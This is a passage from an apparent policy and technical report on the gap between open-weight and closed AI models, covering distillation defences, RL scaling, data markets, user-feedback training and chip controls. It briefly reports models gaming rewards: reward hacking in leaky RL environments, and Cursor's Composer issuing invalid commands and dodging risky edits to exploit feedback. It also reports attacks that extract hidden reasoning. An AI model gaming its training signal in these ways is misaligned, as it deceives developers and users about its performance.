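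The US government made a broader accusation in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out more than five months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Billions of tokens are a lot for fine-tuning, but DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. These quantities are more consistent with distillation contributing heavily to post-training than with the claim that it is the core of everything these companies do.

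Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner (2026) similarly testified to the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but that this was "far from the only factor".

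Nobody has the data to settle whether followers can keep learning from frontier models' outputs. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Benchmark patterns don't help much either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because software skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers put more effort into commercially useful skills.

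CNAS relies instead on indirect evidence. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest so heavily in distillation if it weren't worthwhile, and that China has only a small industry selling expert-written training data, so its developers must get that data elsewhere. These arguments suggest that distillation is useful, but not how useful. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published in July, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions.

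Lambert thinks open developers have caught up in large part through constant distillation, but that reinforcement learning is making distillation less useful. If so, restricting distillation would slow followers but would not determine the balance between open and closed models. Ho agrees that followers will still need to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a closed model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and says some distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on. Followers can therefore keep learning from leading models after they stop imitating those models' answers, though they must pay for the practice runs themselves.

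### What developers do to limit it

OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and encrypt or withhold the exact text. Distillers have tried to make the models reveal it anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which began by early July 2026. Both companies have since tied the hidden reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it, and run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) to catch extraction attempts.

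They also look for networks of accounts acting together. OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often abuse, and shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. Developers can also restrict access to a whole model. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. But this protects little general capability, because anyone can buy the similarly capable Claude Fable 5.2.

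The first results from defenses against distillation look good. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks designed to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

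These figures probably overstate how much followers have lost. OpenAI's covers only the attacks its own testers tried, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices. Anthropic's reduction also applies to reasoning, but followers can still train on ordinary answers. Even a large cut may leave enough data to be useful. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of that, the remaining 10 billion would still be more than twice what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Blocking 99% would have left only a quarter of what DeepSeek used.

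One poorly protected model could also undo much of the effort to prevent distillation. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to whichever provider has the weakest defences. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model, which is especially easy if the weights are public.

The defences have drawbacks that may limit how far developers take them. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid requests, which totalled trillions of tokens. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning because it often shows the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong.

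### What should happen to the lag

If distillation is as central as the US agencies believe, effective defences should lengthen the lag considerably. Assuming that effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula implies that followers who lost a threefold saving in compute would fall about five months further behind. If distillation is only one factor among several and saves them, say, a third of their compute, losing it would add about two months, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation between releases.

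The effect would take some months to appear, because followers can keep using data they have already collected. The defences also arrived gradually. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the rule tying hidden reasoning to its original conversation at first covered only accounts opened from 31 August 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 about two months later, but the rule did not yet cover distillers with older accounts. The match is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule works.

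Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is a better test because the rule covers every account that uses it through Anthropic's developer interface. At the four-to-six-month lag that Epoch measured in early 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and May 2027. If followers had lost a threefold saving, an open-weight model would instead match it between August and October.

Neither outcome would be conclusive. A delay could also come from a chip shortage or from the leaders' larger training budgets. No delay could mean that distillation never mattered much, or that followers found another model to learn from or used their new funding to buy enough compute to make up for the loss.

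Comparing skills would help show whether the defences or a general shortage of compute had delayed followers. If the defences were the cause, the lag should grow more in agentic coding and tool use, which Anthropic says distillers targeted, than in factual knowledge, which distillation transfers poorly. A compute shortage would probably slow followers in both. A steady lag in coding would be harder to interpret, because followers can also improve at coding by practising on problems that software checks automatically.

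## Whether reinforcement learning favours rich closed developers

A developer that loses access to a leading model's answers can still train its own model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts. RL was cheap when DeepSeek used it to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, but developers have since spent far more on it. If the cost keeps rising, RL could give the richest companies another advantage.

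### How the training works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up, in which a model practises on math problems with known answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts 48 problems, 16 times each.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores every attempt, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
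3. The training software compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 3 is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If the attempts at one problem earn scores $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

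$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. PPO, the usual method before GRPO, required training a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would go. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek published GRPO for anyone to use.

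If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues dropped such problems from the round, and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A fixed set of problems therefore gets used up as the model improves.

### Where the cost lies

Generating the attempts is usually the largest cost. In this set-up each attempt could run to 14,336 tokens, so a single round could produce 11 million tokens. A large run needs many rounds. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand mention 20 to 40 million attempts for one model from Thinking Machines, an American developer.

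A rough formula shows how the length of the attempts drives the cost. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. With $N$ active parameters and $n$ attempts of $\ell$ tokens each,

$$\text{RL compute} \approx 8\,N\,n\,\ell.$$

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or just under 3% of V3's pre-training. If the model were learning long agentic tasks and each attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, the share would be 27%. (Real costs are higher, because chips sit idle while slow attempts finish and long texts need extra computation.)

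The developer also has to run the environments in which the model attempts tasks and is scored. A math problem needs only an answer key, but a software task may need a working copy of a program, with tests, that stays available throughout the attempt. Where no program can judge the result, another model has to grade it. Lambert argues that using the best closed models to grade tens of millions of attempts would be "insanely expensive" and probably too slow, so followers need their own graders.

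According to Lambert and Brand, the difficult part of building tasks is now finding problems that are hard for current models and that they can't pass by cheating. The cost of building tasks is mostly skilled labour, unlike the cost of attempts.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its method. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 narrowly beat the full version of o1, released in December, on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and MATH (97.3% to 96.4%), but trailed it on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.7%).

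The RL itself cost little. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL without any worked examples. Khatri and colleagues note that this training took 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pre-training. DeepSeek later said that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Like its earlier figure for V3, this counts only chip rental.

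Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in total and o1 about $4 \times 10^{25}$, though it calls the second figure speculative. The tenfold difference provides almost no evidence about RL, because Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. But it does suggest that a follower could get similar results on math from a base model trained with far less compute.

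DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence that RL methods spread quickly. But the advance DeepSeek copied needed only a small amount of RL, on tasks with answer keys. Advances now tend to need more RL, and more of it is on tasks without answer keys.

### How RL budgets have grown

OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. Open-weight developers followed. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was over 10% of the cost of pre-training, a much larger share than for R1-Zero. The 2026 flagships GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on their predecessors without a new base model, which suggests that the share has kept rising.

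Developers can't keep increasing RL compute tenfold for long. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase brings RL to about 38% and a second to 375%. RL then makes up most of the training compute and can grow little faster than the developer's total budget. A follower whose RL compute is still 10% of its pre-training compute can increase RL tenfold while increasing its total training compute only 1.8 times. A leader that has already done this would need a larger proportional increase in total compute to do it again. For a while, followers may therefore gain more than leaders from each extra dollar, even though leaders spend more. This may partly explain why the gap has not widened as Lambert expected.

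### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out how results improve with RL compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, varying the method, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They found that the pass rate $R_C$ follows an S-shaped curve in the compute $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

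$R_0$ is the pass rate before training, and $A$ is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve predicted later results well. In the largest run, which took 100,000 hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the results of the second half.

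$B$ was about 2 for the recipe they recommend. The table uses that value for a leader and a follower that train the same model on the same tasks, where the follower has a tenth of the leader's RL compute.

| Leader's RL compute | Leader's share of the possible gain | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 1% |
| $3\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 90% | 8% |
| $10\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99% | 50% |
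| $30\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99.9% | 90% |
| $100\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99.99% | 99% |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's RL compute is far behind on the steep part of the curve but only slightly behind near the top. If RL compute grows tenfold with each generation of models, the follower reaches the leader's old position one generation late. By then, the leader has little left to gain from those tasks.

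The leader can avoid this by raising the ceiling $A$, and several ways of doing so cost money. A model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score, as did using larger batches of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover these results, rates increasing model size as the most effective of these methods. A rich developer therefore benefits in two ways from a better base model, which starts out more capable and learns more from the same amount of RL training.

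Other improvements cost almost nothing to adopt once published. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A poorer developer can also use the S-curve to judge a method from a short run, though some methods that look best at small scale turn out worse at large scale. Academic groups are adding to this public knowledge. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), on how to divide a budget for generating attempts, relied partly on a university cluster at Carnegie Mellon.

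The study measured pass rates, which have an upper limit, on math and a little code, and left agentic tasks to future research. It is therefore better evidence about catching up on an established skill than about who will master the next one.

### The market in environments

Developers buy many of their tasks from specialist companies, which hire programmers, lawyers and other professionals to write problems and scoring rules. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers. About two thirds of that revenue went to contractors. Investors expect the market to grow. AfterQuery, a competitor, was worth $300 million in April and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*.

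Lambert wrote in April that a few leading American developers pay "astronomical sums" for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Tasks wear out, which helps explain the discount. Problems that have become too easy for the leader's model may suit a model six months behind, and the vendor has already paid the experts who wrote them. Lambert thinks people overlook how much followers owe to this market because they focus on distillation.

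There is little firm evidence of how much training data Chinese developers buy. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises investigations by Forbes and ChinaTalk. Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year on all kinds of data labelling by American firms, less than Mercor alone took from model developers in six months. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

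SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI, another American vendor, sold Moonshot and Z.ai environments that played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, two 2025 models. But when Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were struck by how little outside data the developers seemed to use. Brand doubts the developers told them everything. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing that Chinese companies wanted to buy more outside data.

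Training on a modest number of tasks can noticeably improve a model. Mercor reported that training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16% to 27%. Mercor was advertising its own product, and a gain on its own test may not carry over to other work.

China is also building its own suppliers, which are about half a year behind Silicon Valley's, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). One of them, UniPat, was less than a year old in September, when it was reportedly raising about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of how a user behaved in an application, and up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Buying 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million,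 which a company such as DeepSeek can afford.

But cheap environments can be faulty. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi published with MiMo v2.6 leaked information through the log of code changes. A model that finds such a leak can earn a high score without solving the problem, and RL then reinforces the cheating. The paper says Chinese developers assign too few people to catching these faults, though CMLKevin and Sun hope to do that auditing themselves. American developers have similar trouble. A check of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI has stopped using, found serious faults in 59% of them.

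### Should American companies sell to Chinese developers?

American export rules restrict chips but not training data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that policymakers have ignored half of what Chinese developers need and could use existing law to stop sales of training data to them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

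The vendors disagree about whether to sell to Chinese developers. Fenkell (2026) explains in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that Scale AI refuses to do so and wants the same standard for every supplier that serves American national security. Scale does defence work, so such a standard would burden its competitors more. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

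Some vendors could stop selling to China without losing much revenue. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a New York Post report that one American vendor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. The same report quotes Representative Michael McCaul warning that vendors must stop working for China if they want government contracts. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, public shaming probably won't work, because reselling an existing dataset is the most profitable thing these vendors do.

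A ban would probably do more to raise followers' costs than to stop them. They would lose the discount and the time saved by buying ready-made tasks, but they could hire experts themselves or buy from Chinese suppliers. Data can also leak. Mercor suffered a large breach in 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes America's advantage in specialised data as rapidly vanishing.

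### Long tasks and costly scoring

In theory, RL favours rich developers most on long tasks, because each attempt costs more and the model learns from fewer of them. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 81% when $p$ is 10%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and under 2% when $p$ is 0.1%. A developer with a weaker base model can therefore spend most of its budget on groups in which every attempt fails. It can reduce this problem by first training on a stronger model's solutions, which raises $p$ before RL begins, or by breaking the task into steps that earn partial credit.

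So far, the length of a task alone has not stopped open-weight models from getting close to closed ones. AISI's cyber ranges take many steps, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a five-month-old Claude model on them. However, a program can check whether an attack on a simulated network has worked. Kimi K3 nearly equalled OpenAI's Sol on work in a computer terminal, where tests can also decide the score. It was clearly behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work, where judging an answer often takes an expert. The cost of scoring a task may therefore matter more than its length.

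This fits Lambert's view that Chinese developers can keep up wherever someone can build an environment that mirrors a benchmark. Keeping up is harder in accounting, law and healthcare because the tasks require specialists and often have to connect to a customer's existing software. Followers can hire specialists too, and may get last year's tasks cheaply. They will find it harder to match a closed developer that also learns from how its paying users respond to the model's work.

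## Private data and user feedback as a lasting advantage

A closed developer with a popular product can see how people use its model and where it fails. Training on this usage data improves the next version, which attracts more users. In an April 2026 list of bets for Interconnects, Lambert argued that reinforcement learning has made this access to real work more valuable. People now use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for tasks in their own jobs. Lambert called this "the first clear technical area" that closed developers can dominate, possibly by training directly on users' reactions.

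### What the loop needs

Such a loop can enlarge a lead without making it grow forever. Suppose a closed developer's research adds $s$ points to its lead in each release cycle. Followers copy what they can, so only a fraction $\delta$ of the old lead survives the cycle. Being ahead also brings extra users, whose data adds $\lambda$ points for every point of lead. The lead $x$ then changes from one cycle to the next as

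$$x_{t+1} = s + (\delta + \lambda)\,x_t,$$

and if $\delta + \lambda$ is below 1, it settles at $s/(1-\delta-\lambda)$. With $\delta = 0.6$ and no useful user data, the lead settles at $2.5s$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it settles at $3.3s$, a third higher. It would keep growing only if $\lambda$ reached 0.4. Nobody has measured $\lambda$, so these numbers are only illustrative.

$\lambda$ is large only if the developer is allowed to train on the sessions and can learn something from them that it couldn't learn more cheaply elsewhere. Followers must also be unable to buy or synthesise equivalent data, or they will soon copy the gains. Finally, the ten-millionth session must still be useful, because if returns diminish quickly, a follower with a modest user base learns almost as much as the leader.

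### Licensed text and company archives

According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), pre-training is now limited by high-quality text rather than compute, and repeating the same text helps less each time. That should favour developers that can license text nobody else has, but better methods can help a developer get more from the text it already has. The paper tests a modified Transformer that matched an ordinary one with 16 to 41% less unique text (the "feedback" in the title does not mean user feedback). The models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so the saving for frontier models is unknown.

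Developers have also begun to buy records of companies' internal work. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in. An IT ticket records the problem, a chat shows engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and a code repository holds the fix. Together, these records show an agent how people get a job done, which the public web rarely does. Mercor, a training-data company, offered up to $300,000 for such records from Warmly, a startup that had announced its sale eight days earlier. Warmly refused. Protege, a data broker, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first part of 2026, compared with about $30 million a year earlier.

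In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' records with a $10 million bid (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* lists 100 million emails, 500 million chat records, 667,563 IT tickets and 516 code repositories. The bid comes to less than two cents per email or chat record. DeepSeek's $15 billion funding round would pay for 1,500 purchases of this size, so price alone won't keep followers out of this market.

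Privacy law might restrict such sales. The sale of Spirit's email messages to Google still needed the bankruptcy judge's approval on 11 November, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026), and the flight attendants' union had objected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief supporting the attendants. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* quotes its general counsel, who doubts that anonymising the messages would fully protect the people in them. A Chinese buyer would probably face stronger objections, though it could look for similar archives at home.

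It is also unclear how much these archives improve a model. No company has published a test comparing them with other training data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Brokers' sales pitches cite more than $45 billion of spending on private data by AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), but that figure looks high compared with the $614 million that Mercor took in over half a year. Expert-written tasks have a better record of improving models, but vendors also sell them to trailing labs, later and at a discount. Buying data therefore looks more likely to give a lab a temporary lead than a lasting advantage.

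### Records of agents at work

Rivals can't buy the logs of a closed developer's agents. A log from Claude Code may contain the user's request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, and the user's corrections. The developer's contracts determine how many of these logs it can train on.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) allows training on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who agree, and Anthropic keeps that data for up to five years. The policy excludes its business, government and education products and anything sent through its developer interface. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) also excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies them into the conversation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also excludes business customers' sessions with its Copilot coding assistant,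 but since 24 April it has trained on those of individual users unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

OpenAI likewise doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default. Some large companies still worry enough to restrict which models their staff may use, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports. Plenty of business material gets through anyway. Wall (2026), in *The great personal data training pipeline*, says nearly half of the people who use AI at work do so through personal accounts whose terms allow training. (Wall was writing for a company that sells a privacy-focused assistant.)

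These terms matter for the forecast because they limit the feedback loop most in professional work. A programmer with a personal Claude Code subscription can contribute every session as training data, while a lawyer using the firm's account contributes none unless the firm has agreed otherwise.

The sessions do seem informative where developers are allowed to use them. GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' sessions raised the share of suggestions programmers accepted in several languages. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested models on real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. When asked to revise the answer, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the objection and 89% of the time with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%.

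The weaker model gained more percentage points, but the stronger one eliminated a larger share of its remaining failures (63% versus 36%). The experiment tested revision rather than training. The automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. Only 48% of the objections applied to everyone asking the same question. The rest were matters of taste, such as wanting a vegan recipe.

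The same study suggests that developers can't simply replace users with another model. The researchers planted errors in some answers, which made the results easier to check. In the cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with the user's help, they asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one just 55% of the time.

### How Cursor trains on live users

The best-documented case of RL on live users comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

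In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though the real reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things. The method works properly only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and with more than 400 million requests a day, Cursor could draw on at least 25 million per round.

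The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That makes the product less distracting, but it is weak evidence that live training teaches a model to solve harder problems.

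Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that each round used billions of tokens of user interactions and took about five hours. Code written by the agent became 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but could add up over many rounds. Cursor hasn't published results showing whether they do.

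Cursor's main argument for using live sessions is that users are much harder to simulate than computers. But a model can learn to exploit live feedback. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor expects users to respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, though each response will cover a complete piece of work.

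### Whether more feedback keeps helping

Statistics gives one reason to expect diminishing returns. If users accept a quarter of a model's suggestions, a company that has seen $n$ of them knows the acceptance rate to within a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}},$$

which is about 0.14 percentage points for 100,000 suggestions and 0.014 for 10 million. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate only ten times as precise, and the smaller sample is already enough to detect most improvements worth having. Adjusting billions of weights is much harder than estimating one rate, however, and Cursor says its training needs large batches to make progress.

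A product with many users still has an advantage in collecting examples of rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions will appear about ten times in ten million sessions, but probably not at all in 100,000. If most of the remaining errors are rare, as they may be in a very good model, the returns from more user data would diminish more slowly.

Little research addresses this question directly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on user feedback improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. In *Ψ-Arena* (2025), a study of AI counsellors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from feedback because its first answers were already good. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved slowly, because it struggled to apply the feedback. Both studies used models that are now old.

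The kind of user feedback a company trains on may matter more than the amount. GitHub first trained Copilot to maximise the share of suggestions that programmers accept, and found that this favoured many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code programmers keep, according to its *The road to better completions*.

Synthetic data could also reduce the need for user data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows mathematically that a fairly small share of real data can stabilise a model repeatedly retrained on its own output. In the simplest case, a fraction $\alpha$ of each new training set is real, and the rest comes from the previous model. The model's distance from the real data is then multiplied by $1-\alpha$ each round, so with 10% real data it falls to about a third of its initial value after ten rounds. This result assumes unlimited samples and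 perfect training. It also requires real data of the right kind, which a follower without users in a field may not have.

### User data on the open side

Publishing weights makes it harder for a developer to learn from users, because the session data stays with whichever company runs the model. But several open-weight developers, including Alibaba and Google, have large products of their own. So does Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, which returned to open weights in October, according to Interconnects (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a rival feedback loop, in which cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots and generate real-world data.

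Companies that build applications can also combine their own users' data with someone else's open weights. Cursor did this with Composer 2, which it based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed the base model and said Cursor had added further pre-training and a large amount of RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price and came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Cursor hasn't shown how much of this performance came from user data and how much from ordinary RL.

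Other companies can copy Cursor's training loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version, but a company can't run it without users. Some application companies also keep their data from closed-model developers. GitHub, for instance, says it won't share Copilot sessions with outside AI model providers.

This undermines the idea that only frontier developers can learn from users, but it doesn't necessarily help open-weight models catch up. Cursor offers Composer through its own software, so Composer is a closed model by the definition used here. User data would narrow the gap only if companies like Cursor published their improved weights or shared the data with the open-weight developer.

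Closed developers may also try to bring more users into their own tools. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert expects them to release their best models in their own products first and offer them to outside software later, partly to prevent distillation. Companies like Cursor would then have a weaker product for a while and might lose some of the users whose sessions they train on.

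### Which fields should diverge first

The table sets Lambert's forecasts for coding and professional work beside one for industry.

| Field | Who holds the useful data | How to judge the work | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with tests | Anyone, through public code | Automatic tests | Open-weight models stay close (Lambert) |
| Coding directed by a user | Companies that make coding tools | The user's reactions | Closed models can dominate (Lambert) |
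| Law, accounting, healthcare | Firms, hospitals and their software suppliers | Mostly experts | Closed models pull ahead (Lambert) |
| Factories, logistics, robotics | The companies that use the models | Results in operation | Open models gain data through use (*Two Loops*) |

The two rows on coding explain an apparent conflict in Lambert's forecasts. In February, Lambert named coding as the one field where open models should stay close, but in April cited Claude Code and Codex as examples of where closed developers could dominate. Both forecasts can be right if open-weight models keep up on well-defined programming problems but do worse in long sessions where the brief changes. Lambert already notices that users have to restart open models more often than Claude or Codex as a session gets longer.

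So far the advantage has been small. In February, Lambert listed user data, compute and purchased data among the resources that had given closed developers only "relatively fine margins". The broad benchmarks since April don't show the gap clearly widening either, though they mostly don't measure long sessions with a real user.

In law and accounting, user feedback is a weaker reason to expect the gap to widen than the cost of expert-written data, because most valuable sessions take place on business accounts, which closed developers exclude from training by default. Suppliers of professional software may have better access, since their contracts often let them train on customers' financial records and legal documents, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026). A supplier could train an open-weight model on those records, as Cursor did with code,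 and sell lawyers a specialised alternative to Claude or GPT without releasing the trained model.

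## Chips and export controls

Reinforcement learning and experiments need chips, and most developers of strong open-weight models are in China, where the best chips are hard to get. The US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it also restricted which chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. If the restrictions work, they raise $R$, the leaders' compute advantage in the lag formula, for most open-weight developers.

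Washington can restrict China's access to advanced AI chips because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. China also struggles to make substitutes. Its factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits. They instead expose each layer of a chip several times on older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee.

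Feith (2026), arguing for stricter controls in testimony to the Senate (*AI and the American Dream*), says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper attributes part of the model's lag to too little compute, and Lin Junyang said that serving customers used up most of Qwen's compute. But these statements don't show how much of the shortage is due to export controls. Chan points out that Chinese start-ups also have much less money than their American competitors.

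### Four years of changing rules

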